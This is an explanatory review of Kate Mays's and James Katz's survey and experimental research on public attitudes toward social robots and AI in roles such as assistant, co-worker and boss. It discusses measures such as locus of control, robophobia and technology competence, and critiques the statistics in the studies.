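# Kate Mays's research with James Katz on public attitudes toward social robots

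## The robot studies by Katz and Halpern that came first

Kate K. Mays is a communication researcher who studies how the public judges robots and artificial intelligence. She teaches at the University of Vermont, and much of her work on robots grew out of a collaboration with James E. Katz, a professor of emerging media at Boston University. They study who treats robots as tools and who treats them as social actors. Their evidence comes mostly from questionnaires in which people look at a robot or read about one, then rate how much they agree with a list of statements. The researchers then look for personal traits associated with more or less favorable answers.

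Mays's curriculum vitae lists a degree in English and American studies from Georgetown University and four years on the staff of the journal *Academic Medicine* before graduate school at Boston University. She was Katz's research assistant there from 2017 to 2020 and received her PhD in 2021. The two edited a book on journalism and social media in 2019 and have written together on AI in classrooms, customer service, privacy and robots. She also did some of her robot research without Katz. The library record of her dissertation, *Humanizing robots?* (2021), lists James Cummings, also of Boston University, beside her. She joined the University of Vermont in 2023 after a postdoctoral post at Syracuse University. Her Vermont profile gives her focus as AI and social robots, and how public and expert opinion can inform technology and policy.

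Katz studied robots before he worked with Mays. He had written about the internet and mobile phones since the 1990s, and in 2004 he founded a center for mobile communication studies at Rutgers University. He did his first robot studies with Daniel Halpern, who was finishing a doctorate at Rutgers while teaching at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. The fullest account of these studies is Halpern and Katz (2013), in *Close But Not Stuck*. A two-page conference paper came before it, and a longer journal article followed. Mays later adopted two of their measures, and in 2019 she, Katz and S. Krongard presented a conference paper titled "Robots revisited".

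### Tools, social actors and how to measure the difference

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people socially, for example as a companion, carer or receptionist. The idea that people might respond to one as they would to a person comes from research on ordinary computers. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people treat computers in some ways as they treat other people. Byron Reeves and Nass argued in their 1996 book *The Media Equation* that people fall back on social habits when a machine has a voice or a face, or shows emotion. Lombard and Xu have since tried to update this line of work for newer media.

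Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that are not human. Halpern and Katz cite a 2003 analysis of online forums about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in which 42% of participants wrote of the dog as having intentions and 38% as having feelings. It is unclear how many meant this literally, since someone can say "please" to a machine and still be sure that it is a tool. Mays's later work therefore also uses the idea of ontological belief, which is a person's view of whether a robot is a tool, a person-like being or something in between.

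To answer the second half of the question, who does which, researchers need measures of people. Perceived technology competence is how capable people say they feel with technology. Robophobia is fear of or aversion to robots, which researchers measure by agreement with questionnaire statements; it is not a clinical diagnosis. Locus of control is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than chance or others, decide what happens to them, and people with an "internal" locus believe this strongly. Halpern and Katz did not use locus of control in 2013. *AI as a boss?* (Mays, Lei and colleagues, 2021), which reports a national survey from 2019, first used it in this research.

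Factor analysis finds questionnaire items that people answer alike, which may therefore measure one underlying attitude. Regression estimates how an outcome changes with each of several predictors while the others stay fixed. A standardized coefficient, written β, gives that change in standard deviations, so a β of 0.2 means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor goes with a 0.2-standard-deviation increase in the outcome. An unstandardized coefficient, B, gives the change in points on the original scale. Halpern and Katz use β in their text, but the notes to their tables show that the regression figures are unstandardized, so they are labeled B here.

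### Three pictures and two scales

Halpern and Katz started from Joseph Walther's social information processing model, which holds that people who communicate by email or chat can learn to judge each other's personalities from text, given enough time and messages. Early theorists had expected such communication to stay cold and impersonal because it lacks tone, gesture and facial expression. Halpern and Katz reasoned that this skill might transfer to robots. People with long practice at recognizing the person behind a screen name or a cartoon figure should also see more human qualities in a robot, and should therefore be more willing to have robots around them.

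To test this, they recruited undergraduates from six communication courses at a large university in the northeastern United States. The students were aged 18 to 30, with an average age of 20. Each saw one of three pictures, chosen at random. One showed Romeo, a French humanoid robot designed to help elderly and disabled people, and another showed AIBO. The third showed a robot with what Halpern and Katz describe as "an extreme robotic appearance". They call it an android, which is confusing because the word usually means a robot that passes for human. The students then filled in an online questionnaire, rating most statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 8 (strongly agree).

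Eight of the statements made up the human-likeness scale, which ran from 1 to 8. The average score was 3.25 among students who saw the humanoid, 2.93 for the android and 2.73 for the dog. The humanoid's average was significantly higher than the other two, but the difference between the android and the dog was not statistically significant. All three averages were well below the scale's midpoint of 4.5, so students generally rejected the idea that robots have human qualities, though those who saw the humanoid rejected it slightly less strongly. Which picture a student saw accounted for about 2% of the variation in students' answers.

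The other outcome was robotic social distance. Beginning in the 1920s, the sociologist Emory Bogardus measured prejudice by asking people how close they would let members of another racial or ethnic group come. Halpern and Katz rewrote seven of his statements to be about robots. Students said whether it was fine to have robots teaching in schools, working in the neighborhood, or "living in houses with people". Despite the scale's name, a high score means willingness to have robots close.

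The picture made no statistically detectable difference on this scale, but women scored about half a point lower than men (B = −0.56). That gap is as large as the one associated with a difference of nearly two points on the human-likeness scale. Women and men did not differ significantly in how human-like they found robots (B = −0.06), so the gap in acceptance can't be explained by women seeing robots as more machine-like and men seeing them as more human, as earlier research had suggested they do. The questionnaire data don't show what does explain it.

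Halpern and Katz's predictions about online life were partly right. They measured engagement with avatars, the figures that stand for a user in a game or virtual world, by asking students questions such as whether they feel angry when something upsetting happens to theirs. They measured sense of online community with a 14-item scale that included statements such as "I feel at home online". Both measures predicted human-likeness (B = 0.20 for avatar engagement, 0.13 for online community) and acceptance (0.14 and 0.15). Neither outcome was predicted by hours spent on the internet or by having used Second Life, a virtual world in which people meet through avatars. Halpern and Katz conclude that how people use the technology matters, but how much they use it does not. Contrary to their prediction, feeling competent with phones and computers did not predict higher scores either.

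With every predictor included, the models explained 11.7% of the variance in human-likeness and 22.6% of the variance in acceptance. These figures are respectable for survey research on attitudes, though they leave more than three quarters of the variance in acceptance unexplained.

### Does seeing a robot as human lead people to accept it?

Perceived human-likeness was the strongest single addition to the acceptance model, raising the variance explained by 8.8 percentage points. Each extra point on the human-likeness scale was associated with 0.275 points more acceptance. Halpern and Katz wanted to show mediation as well as correlation. In their theory, online experience makes people see robots as more human, and this perception then makes people more accepting of robots.

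The human-likeness scale may not measure whether students saw human qualities in robots. It combines a factual belief ("Most robots have emotions of their own") with moral views, such as that robots should have rights as pets or people do and that it is wrong to mistreat or abuse a robot. A student might well think it wrong to kick a robot dog because kicking things is a nasty habit, without believing the dog has feelings. Students who agreed with one item did tend to agree with the others (Cronbach's α, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of items, was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1). But the attitude behind their answers could as easily be general goodwill toward robots, which would predict letting them into the neighborhood almost by definition. The items are also about robots in general, although Halpern and Katz describe the scale as a rating of the robot in the picture. Mays,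 Cummings and Katz later built a scale that treats views on robot rights as a separate attitude.

The statistical test of the chain was weak too. Halpern and Katz say the model had a "poor but acceptable fit", which is generous. They report a χ² of 8.1 with one degree of freedom and a p-value of .07, which would mean that the model and the data do not differ significantly. But that χ² gives a p-value of about .004, so they do differ. The indirect effects, meaning the part of each influence that runs through human-likeness, were 0.021 for online community and 0.015 for avatar engagement. On the second figure, a student who moved from the bottom of the avatar scale to the top would gain about a tenth of a point of acceptance by this path. Multiplying the coefficients in the regression tables gives larger values, roughly 0.035 and 0.054, and Halpern and Katz do not explain the discrepancy. They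 concede in their conclusion that the approach "may not adequately characterize the situation".

The students answered everything in one sitting, so even a better-fitting model would not have shown which way the influence runs. People may grant robots more human qualities because they already like them. Halpern and Katz randomly assigned only the pictures, so these offer the cleanest test of cause and effect. Seeing the humanoid raised perceived human-likeness but did not change acceptance. Halpern and Katz emphasize this result and consider what would follow for design if human appearance is irrelevant to social acceptability.

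That reads too much into a null result. The dog picture lowered human-likeness by 0.52 points compared with the humanoid. If each point of human-likeness corresponds to 0.275 points of acceptance, the dog should have lowered acceptance by about 0.14. The observed drop was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.115. This is very close to what the theory predicts, but the study was too small to distinguish a difference of that size from chance. Doing so would have taken roughly five times as many students. The safer conclusion is that a still picture changes very little, and Halpern and Katz recommend using video of robots with people in future work.

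The printed paper also has some inconsistencies. The abstract gives the sample as 874, the method section as 789 and the regression tables as 748. The last two are easy enough to reconcile, because 36 of the 789 students had no recorded gender and the regressions control for gender, but the 874 remains unexplained. The text also swaps two coefficients, so it reports the larger drop in human-likeness for the android, while the table and the group averages show it for the dog. These discrepancies don't overturn the main findings. The more serious limit is that the sample consisted of communication students in their teens and twenties at one university, as Halpern and Katz acknowledge.

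### Fear, religion and the jobs people would give to robots

The conference paper *Unveiling robotophobia and cyber-dystopianism* (Halpern and Katz, 2012) examined gender, technology and religion as influences on the two kinds of unease named in its title. Katz and Halpern (2014) treated the subject more fully in *Attitudes towards robots suitability for various jobs as affected robot appearance*, an opinion survey of 878 college students. Factor analysis of the answers produced three attitudes, which they named Robot-Liking, Robotphobia and Cyber-Dystopianism, so liking robots and fearing them need not be two ends of one scale. The analysis also sorted occupations into three groups: social companionship, surveillance and personal assistance.

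Students high in Robotphobia thought robots less suitable for all three kinds of work. Students high in Robot-Liking thought them more suitable for companionship and surveillance, but Katz and Halpern report no such link for personal assistants. Perhaps an assistant is enough like an ordinary appliance that people can want one without liking robots, while fear puts people off robots of any kind. Mays and colleagues cite the article for a related point, that people accept robots more readily for assistance and menial labor, and they centered their own survey on rank and role.

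This article is probably not independent evidence. Its sample of 878 is close to the 874 in the abstract of the 2013 paper, and both surveys varied the robot's appearance and asked students about religion, technical competence and avatars. Katz and Halpern submitted the article in April 2012, a month after the Boston conference where they presented the short paper. All three publications may well rest on one round of data collection, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between separate studies.

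The finding on religion has held up least well. Religion might be expected to matter because Judaism and Christianity draw a firm line between beings with souls and objects, while Shinto, for example, allows that any worldly thing may have a soul. In the 2013 paper, students from what Halpern and Katz call Judeo-Christian religions, in which they included Islam, were a little less accepting of robots than students from eastern religions (B = −0.19). The difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant once the measures of online life were added to the model. A bigger problem for the argument is that religion did not predict human-likeness, where a belief about souls should have an effect. Halpern and Katz nonetheless call religion a strong predictor of acceptance.

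The 2014 article linked fear of robots to religiosity, and Webster and Ivanov (2024), in *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, call it a pioneering study for that reason. They tested the link on 1,263 adults from about a hundred countries. More religious people were slightly more negative about robots (β = −0.08), but religiosity alone explained only about 0.5% of the variance. The effect disappeared when Webster and Ivanov controlled for people's views on whether robots benefit society and whether they dehumanize it. Religion could affect attitudes through those views, in which case controlling for them hides a real but very small influence.

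Gender predicts attitudes toward robots more consistently, though not in every study. In the survey reported in *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU*, men were more favorable than women on all three measures. Webster and Ivanov found no gender effect in their regression. *Telerobotic Intergroup Contact* reports that Israeli Jewish women rated robots about 11 points lower than men did on a feeling thermometer, while Palestinian men and women did not differ. According to *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work*, Finnish women workers were less comfortable than men with using a robot as a tool, but no less comfortable with having one as a colleague. Because the gap varies with the country and the robot's role, it looks more like a product of circumstances than a fixed difference between the sexes.

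The most surprising result is that people who felt competent with technology were no more relaxed about robots. Halpern and Katz found no relation in either direction in 2013, and in the 2014 article, as Mays and colleagues report it, people who felt more technically competent were more wary of what robots would do to society. Halpern and Katz in 2013, and later Mays and colleagues, suggest that people who know technology well may be more aware of its faults. Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found more robophobia among people who felt less competent. This finding and the 2014 one can both be true if fear of robots and worry about their effects on society are separate attitudes, as the 2014 factor analysis suggests.

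Mays and Katz adapted the robophobia index and the competence scale from the 2014 article for their 2019 survey. Halpern and Katz had built their competence scale in 2013 from a 2010 study of mobile phones and civic life. Its four statements are about finding phones, computers and technology in general easy to use, and two of them reappear almost word for word in the 2019 questionnaire. A high score therefore means that someone finds everyday devices easy to use, whether or not they have ever dealt with a robot.

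## The 2019 national survey on AI as assistant, co-worker and boss

The students in Katz and Halpern's studies came from one university, and most of the questions about living with robots didn't specify who would be in charge. In 2019 Mays and colleagues asked adults across the United States whether they would be comfortable with an AI as their assistant, co-worker, manager or national leader.

Qualtrics, a survey company, ran the questionnaire online in February and March 2019. It used quotas for gender, age, race, income and education to recruit 2,254 respondents, whose average age was 46.5. The abstract describes the sample as representative, but quotas make a sample resemble the population only on the traits they cover. People who answer online surveys for pay may find technology easier than most people do, and ease with technology is one of the traits under study. Mays and colleagues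 acknowledge the general problem.

Respondents first read a definition of AI agents as "smart computers that put into action decisions that they make by themselves". Such an agent doesn't need a body, so the results apply to robots only by extension. The definition also emphasizes independence, which matters for the explanation Mays and colleagues later gave. Respondents then rated their comfort with an AI agent in eight roles, from 1 (not comfortable at all) to 5 (very comfortable). Mays and colleagues adapted the list from a 2017 consumer report by the telecoms company Ericsson, but dropped an item about uploading your mind and becoming an AI yourself because it made people in a trial run doubt that the survey was serious.

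Respondents were less comfortable with an AI the more power its role gave it. At least 70% were uncomfortable with an AI as country leader, mayor, company leader or manager. Fewer were uncomfortable with one as a work advisor (58%) or co-worker (47%). Personal assistant was the only role in which more people were comfortable with an AI (39%) than uncomfortable (36%), and a quarter were neither.

### One attitude or two

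Mays and colleagues used factor analysis to find out whether the eight ratings reflected one attitude or several. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the ratings it accounts for, with each question contributing one unit. The first factor had an eigenvalue of 5.77, or 72% of the total of eight, and the second had 1.04, or 13%. A common rule is to keep any factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since a factor below that accounts for less variation than a single question. The second factor passed by 0.04, so in a slightly different sample it might have failed, leaving a single attitude of comfort with AI in general.

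The second factor's size relative to the later ones is a better reason to keep it than the rule. The first two factors leave only 1.19 units for the other six, about 0.2 each, so the second is roughly five times the size of the average factor after it. Most of the difference between respondents was in how comfortable they were with AI overall, but a smaller part depended on the role.

A loading shows how closely a question is tied to a factor when the other factor is held fixed. Country leader, mayor, company leader and manager all loaded between 0.86 and 0.97 on the first factor, which Mays and colleagues named "AI in power". Co-worker (0.84) and assistant (0.88) loaded on the second, "AI as peer". The work advisor (0.57) and the therapist (0.47) were weaker fits. They kept the advisor as a peer because its simple correlation with that factor, 0.81, matched the assistant's. They left the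 therapist out of both measures and suggested that comfort with AI may have three dimensions. A therapist doesn't outrank a patient but can have a lot of influence over one, so the role is hard to place on a scale of rank. The role also depends on empathy, which many respondents thought AI lacks.

The names of the two measures are a little misleading. Only one of the four "AI in power" questions is about a person's own manager, and two are about politicians, so despite the paper's title, the measure covers attitudes to an AI president as much as to an AI boss. "AI as peer" includes the assistant, a subordinate role. Respondents also rated the roles in a fixed order. Someone who has just rejected an AI president may reject an AI mayor partly to be consistent, which would make the power questions look more alike than they are.

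### Which people are comfortable with which role

Mays and colleagues then ran the same regression on each measure, and the table gives the standardized coefficients. Extraversion here means enjoying other people's company, and neuroticism means being prone to tension and worry. Communication apprehension, or anxiety about speaking with others, has four entries because the researchers measured it separately for four situations.

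| Predictor | AI in power (β) | AI as peer (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | −0.29 | −0.14 |
| Communication apprehension: groups | 0.03 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Communication apprehension: meetings | 0.12 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Communication apprehension: one to one | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Communication apprehension: speeches | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Perceived technology competence | 0.07 | 0.16 |
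| Robophobia | −0.15 | −0.27 |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Age | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Being a woman | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| Variance explained | 24.9% | 19.6% |

Income and education made no significant difference to either measure.

The two columns differ most in which kind of trait explains attitudes. Locus of control and communication apprehension, which are unrelated to technology, added 15.7 percentage points to the variance explained for AI in power but only 4.6 for AI as peer. Technology competence and robophobia added 3.2 points for AI in power and 10.3 for AI as peer. People seem to respond to an AI colleague as they would to a new piece of technology, while their attitudes to an AI ruler have more to do with how they see themselves.

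Locus of control, measured by statements about controlling one's own life, has the largest coefficient. If two people are alike on every other measure but one averages 3 out of 5 on these statements and the other averages 4, the second is predicted to be 0.47 points less comfortable with AI in power on the five-point scale, and 0.23 points less comfortable with an AI peer. The standard errors are about 0.04, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between those two figures. But one point of locus of control is a big gap, about 1.4 standard deviations, and half a point of comfort would rarely turn an opponent of AI government into a supporter.

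The demographic effects are smaller. Comfort falls by 0.004 points with each year of age, so a 70-year-old is predicted to score 0.2 points below a 20-year-old. Women scored 0.18 points lower than men on AI as peer and 0.08 points lower on AI in power, though the second difference narrowly missed significance (p ≈ .07). According to the abstract, women were less comfortable with AI "in various roles", but the regressions support this only for the peer roles. They also don't show that the gender gap disappears when the AI is in charge, because the two estimates are close and imprecise.

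The result for technology competence conflicts with Katz and Halpern's finding that technically confident students were more wary of robots' effects on society. Mays and colleagues suggest that people who are competent with technology understand how AI works, notice it in devices they already own and rely less on frightening stories about it. This explanation is plausible, but the survey did not measure respondents' knowledge of AI.

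### Why a sense of control might make people resist AI

The result for locus of control was the reverse of an earlier finding. Mays and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which people with an internal locus were more positive about computers. They attribute the difference to AI's independence, since an ordinary computer follows instructions, whereas an AI agent, as the survey defined it, acts on its own decisions. People who believe that they run their own lives may therefore see AI as a threat to the control they value. The effect was stronger for an AI boss than for an AI assistant, which is consistent with this explanation.

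The same pattern could have other causes, because the survey measured everything once and shows only which answers go together. People who feel powerless may be unhappy with the people now in charge. A few respondents wrote that they would welcome AI in the military, the police or government because they distrusted what people were doing there. Such discontent would link a weak sense of control to comfort with AI in power, even if nobody felt threatened by an independent machine. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some respondents that they could overrule the AI and others that they could not.

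Careless answering might also explain the negative correlation between locus of control and comfort with AI in power. Someone who clicks at random will average about 3 on every five-point scale. The average respondent scored 3.54 on locus of control, and the average for AI in power must have been below 3, since at least 70% were uncomfortable with each of the four roles. Random clickers would therefore appear to have a weaker sense of control than the average respondent and to be more comfortable with AI in power. Enough of them would produce a negative correlation by themselves, and it would be weaker for AI as peer, where ordinary answers were nearer the middle. Mays and colleagues included two attention checks, which should have caught the worst cases, but they still had to discard 360 of the 842 comments they received as off-topic or nonsense. It is hard to say how much of the effect,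 if any, comes from inattention.

The result for communication apprehension is harder to interpret. Past studies had linked it to anxiety about computers, yet in this survey people who were nervous about speaking were more comfortable with AI in both kinds of role. Mays and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that people don't treat an AI as a stand-in for a human, so talking to one may not make them as nervous. If so, the effect should be largest for assistants and co-workers, whom people talk to every day, but it was larger for AI in positions of power, such as head of state, where few people would ever talk to it.

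The regression may partly explain the unexpected result for nervousness. Nervous speakers tend to be introverted and prone to worry, but in the table introversion and worry go with less comfort while nervousness goes with more. Because the regression holds the other traits fixed, its result for nervousness describes something like a person who dreads giving speeches but is otherwise outgoing and calm. When predictors overlap this much, a coefficient can even have the opposite sign from the simple correlation. Mays and colleagues report neither the simple correlations nor a check for overlap, so it remains unclear whether nervous speakers overall like AI more than other people do.

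The robophobia result needs less explaining, because fearing robots is close to not wanting to work beside an AI. Mays and colleagues acknowledge that they added the measure after collecting the data, as the closest they had to one for anxiety about technology. The measure is about robots, while the outcome is about AI agents.

### What respondents said AI lacks

The 482 usable comments give some idea of why respondents rated AI as they did. Mays and colleagues sorted them by theme but did not report how common each theme was. The longest list was of qualities respondents said AI lacks, including emotion, empathy, compassion, moral judgment, common sense, creativity and wisdom. Some wrote that AI has no life experience, or that it isn't sentient and has no soul. Respondents gave these as reasons to keep it out of leadership, therapy and mentoring.

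Other respondents said AI was good at things like calculation, translation and staying objective, and wanted it for routine work. Those who didn't reject AI agents outright typically wanted a human to make the final decision. One wrote that AI "should only be used as an advisory not the final decision maker". Some worried about the people behind AI, fearing that programmers might build in their own biases, companies might put profit first, and hackers might take over. Some feared for jobs, including one who refused to use self-checkout tills, and others felt that AI endangers what makes humans unique, which researchers call identity threat.

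These comments fit the idea that people resist AI because they want to stay in control, but they are weak evidence for it. Respondents wrote them right after rating an AI president and an AI boss, so power was already on their minds. Mays and colleagues also did not compare the comments with the writers' scores on locus of control, so it is unclear whether the people who asked for human control were the ones who felt most in control of their own lives.

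### Later surveys by Mays and Katz

Mays and Katz returned to the subject in two 2024 papers with Ekaterina Novozhilova as first author. For the first, they surveyed 1,150 US adults through Qualtrics between April and June 2021, using the same definition of an AI agent. This time they asked about AI managing particular kinds of work. They chose some occupations that the researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had rated as likely to be automated, such as supermarket and sewage plant work, and some rated as unlikely, such as surgery and teaching. The survey also covered four personnel decisions.

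Average comfort was 2.82 out of 5 for the occupations likely to be automated, 2.30 for the unlikely ones and 2.29 for personnel decisions, all below the midpoint. Of the personnel decisions, people minded AI setting work schedules least and deciding whom to fire most. The three kinds of work that people least wanted AI to manage were surgery, air traffic control and therapy, the role that fitted neither factor in 2019.

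People with a more internal locus of control were again less comfortable, in all three areas. The new regressions left out communication apprehension, neuroticism and robophobia, and they passed the researchers' check for overlapping predictors, so overlap is unlikely to have created the 2019 finding. Careless answering could still have contributed to both findings, since the samples came from the same kind of online panel.

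Greater technology competence was again associated with more comfort. The demographic results were less consistent, with age mattering only in 2019 and income only in 2021. The published means, standard deviations and reliabilities for locus of control and technology competence in 2021 match those for 2019 to two decimal places. Two separate samples would hardly ever match so closely, so somebody probably copied the numbers from the earlier paper by mistake. This mistake would not necessarily affect the regression results.

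This work predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The researchers describe their 2021 results as a historical reference point and say the effect of locus of control may reverse. If people come to see AI as a tool they direct, those who like to be in control might welcome it.

The second paper could not test this because its survey did not measure locus of control. Novozhilova, Mays and Katz, joined by Sejin Paik, surveyed 1,506 US adults in August 2023 about AI in education, healthcare and the creative arts. They split trust into ability, meaning whether AI is capable of a task, and benevolence, meaning whether using it would be in the best interest of the student, patient or audience. According to the abstract, people rated ability above benevolence in all three fields, but the results section describes the opposite for healthcare. Of the five healthcare tasks, talking with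 patients in therapy scored lowest on both.

Familiarity with AI mattered more in this survey than age, gender or education. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rated it as more capable in every field, with a β of 0.26 in healthcare. But they were less likely to think using it in education would benefit students. Knowing more about AI may therefore make people more impressed by it but no happier to see it used. The 2019 survey could not have detected this difference, because a single comfort rating combines people's views of AI's capability with their views of its use.

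### Polls on AI bosses and AI decisions in 2025 and 2026

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults that March, includes the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 question about managers. Eighty percent were unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor, assigning their tasks and setting their schedule, and 15% were willing. This does not show a rise from the 70% or more who were uncomfortable with an AI manager in 2019, because the 2019 survey measured comfort among an online panel and offered a neutral answer, whereas Quinnipiac called a random sample and asked about taking a job.

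Men and women gave almost the same answer, with 80% and 81% unwilling. People in households earning under $50,000 were the most willing, at 20%, compared with 11% to 13% in the higher income groups. In the 2021 survey, by contrast, people with higher incomes were more comfortable with AI making personnel decisions, though the two surveys used different questions and samples. The Quinnipiac result may reflect that people in low-paid jobs often already have little say over their tasks and hours, so would lose less by answering to a machine.

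Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* summarizes a July 2026 online survey of 5,154 adults for the National AI Opinion Monitor, which asked who should make certain decisions. Fewer than one in 10 would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier access to a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% would exclude AI altogether, but 34% would let it assist with hiring as long as it did not have the final say. Respondents to the 2019 survey made much the same distinction between assisting and deciding in their comments, and people still made it in 2026, when 27% of Americans used AI every day.

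People are not always comfortable with AI even when a human is in charge. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 53% were comfortable with AI helping the police to identify suspects. Only 30% were comfortable with companies using it to screen job applications, 27% with banks using it to screen loan applications and 23% with its use on health insurance claims. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggests that people may see policing as protecting society rather than as a judgment on them personally. Far more people expect to apply for a job than to become a suspect. The 2019 survey varied the AI's rank, so it could not measure how much people's comfort depends on whether they are the ones being judged.

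Doubts about AI's moral judgment are also still common. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring and found that 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Trust in AI to make unbiased decisions was somewhat higher, at 32%. The 2019 commenters also credited AI with objectivity more readily than with morals.

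Better performance might not remove the resistance. In its 2026 poll, Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. Some of the 81% may have reasoned that two readers catch more errors than one. But the 14% chose the supposedly less accurate reader, so accuracy was not their objection.

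## The experiment on what makes people humanize or fear a robot

Every respondent to the 2019 survey read the same definition of an AI agent, so the survey could compare people's attitudes but not their reactions to different machines. In her doctoral research at Boston University, Mays ran an online experiment that varied how human a robot's body looked, its gender, and its status relative to the participant. The 2 × 2 × 3 design had two levels of human-likeness, two genders and three levels of status (presumably below, equal to and above the participant), making twelve versions of the robot. Participants also answered questions about their personality, experience with technology and beliefs about robots.

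Mays's dissertation opens with two opposite predictions. People might be wary of robots because popular culture has shown them as threats to human primacy for decades, but research on other technologies suggests that people will treat robots socially. The dissertation's subtitle mentions only the robot's appearance and status, but Mays's curriculum vitae lists a $5,000 grant from 2020 for a project on both "technological and individual traits", so she seems to have planned from early on to compare robots' traits with people's.

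Mays published the humanization results with Cummings and the robophobia results as sole author. Katz is not an author of either paper, though he and Mays had worked on related questions. In 2020 they presented survey results on how men and women perceive gendered robots, and a comparison of Taiwan and mainland China that looked at both robot features and personal traits.

The two papers describe the same three robot features and share measures of locus of control and technology competence. They almost certainly draw on the same participants. If so, they report one experiment and are not independent evidence, and an unusual sample would affect both sets of results.

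### Who humanized the robot and who feared it

Mays and Cummings (2023), in *The Power of Personal Ontologies*, measured humanization by how much participants liked a robot, how human-like they found it and how far they thought it was entitled to rights. These measures can differ, since people can be fond of a robot vacuum cleaner without finding it human. Participants who had encountered robots in real life humanized them more, as did those who felt competent with technology. Participants with a more internal locus of control humanized them less, as did those who took a negative view of robots in the media. The robot's features had less influence than these differences among participants.

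The link with past exposure may exist because meeting a robot makes people see it as more of a social being. But few people had met a social robot by 2020, and some of those who had may have sought one out because they already liked robots.

Mays and Cummings conclude that people's "ontological understanding" of robots matters more than the technology's features. People do differ in what they take robots to be. Mays, Lei and Katz (2020), in *Living with Robots*, sorted 591 written survey comments by theme and found that 32.5% were about robots as tools or machines, 26.9% were about relationships between humans and robots, and 10% were about whether robots are alive or how they look. But the four predictors of humanization (exposure, competence, locus of control and opinions of media robots) are not beliefs about what kind of thing a robot is, so linking them to "personal ontologies" is an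 interpretation. Mays also wrote about relationships with robots in a 2022 chapter, *Possibility or peril?*, whose subtitle refers to the "emotional choreography" of social robots in people's dealings with others and with themselves.

The results on fear support the emphasis on beliefs more directly. Mays found that the robot's human-likeness, gender and status had no significant effect on fear. The strongest predictors were participants' media-influenced ideas of what robots are, and their beliefs about whether robots threaten human identity, are moral and can act on their own. Participants with a more internal locus of control, higher neuroticism or lower technology competence were also more afraid.

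The result for locus of control fits the 2019 survey, in which people who felt in charge of their own lives were less comfortable with AI. It also makes careless answering a less likely explanation for that earlier finding. If most people rate both their control over their lives and their technical competence above the middle of the scale, random answers would push both traits' correlations with robophobia in the same direction, but Mays found correlations in opposite directions.

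Fear of robots could also change how much control people feel they have. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort in unequal social structures*, a PsyPost article, describes an experiment on 270 Chinese participants that tested whether reading about the threat from robots lowers the sense of personal control. The researchers concluded that such threats nudge people toward preferring hierarchy, and they interpreted this preference as a way of compensating. If fear does lower the sense of control, frightened people should report less control. In Mays's experiment they reported more, so this effect could not have produced the relationship she found between fear and control, and would have partly hidden it.

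### Comparing a person's traits with a robot's features

The claim that individual traits "prevail over" robot traits compares two things that the experiment treats very differently. Participants bring their whole range of personalities, formed over a lifetime. The robot comes only in the versions that the researchers chose, and participants in an online study typically see it for a few minutes at most.

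How much a feature seems to matter depends heavily on which robots the researchers choose. Suppose half the participants see one robot, half see another, and the two groups' average fear differs by *d* standard deviations. Which robot people saw then explains *d*²/(*d*² + 4) of the variance in fear. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations gives 1%. If the two robots had been twice as far apart in human-likeness, and fear rises in proportion to human-likeness, the difference would be 0.4 and the share nearly 4%. Human-likeness would have the same effect in both experiments but look almost four times as important in the second. A ranking of traits above features could therefore change with a different set of robots.

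A result may also be nonsignificant only because the sample was too small, as in Halpern and Katz's picture experiment. An experiment needs about 780 people, split between two versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It would need about four times as many to detect an effect of that size that appears in only one of two equally common conditions, for example if human-likeness frightened people only when the robot was their superior.

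Some of the beliefs that best predicted robophobia are close to fear in meaning. Someone who agrees that robots endanger what makes humans distinct has already expressed a worry about robots, so it is no surprise if the same person agrees with statements about fearing them. The fear may also lead to the beliefs. A person who dislikes robots might remember *The Terminator* better than *Robot & Frank*, a film about an old man and his robot helper, and might then say that the media show robots as dangerous. The researchers varied only the robot's features, so the experiment can't show whether the beliefs or the fear came first. These objections apply less to neuroticism and locus of control, because the questions that measure them don't normally mention robots.

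Beliefs about robots also differ from personality in that a robot can change them. If a very human-like robot frightens people by making them feel that human identity is under threat, a regression that controls for identity threat would hide that effect of the robot's appearance. Comparing average fear across the twelve versions of the robot, without adjusting for beliefs, avoids this problem.

### Robots that threaten human identity

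Other researchers have found that a robot's appearance does raise the sense of threat. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, start from social identity theory, which holds that people want their groups to be distinct from others and that too much similarity blurs the boundary. They compare highly human-like robots to impostors, people who claim to belong to a group without meeting its conditions, and cite research in which gay participants judged that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundaries between groups. On this theory, androids are the most threatening robots because they could pass for people.

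This differs from the better-known "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 idea that people warm to robots as they become more human-like, but suddenly find them repellent when the resemblance is nearly complete. Mori described a reaction to a particular figure, whereas Ferrari and colleagues asked whether people think such robots would damage humans as a group.

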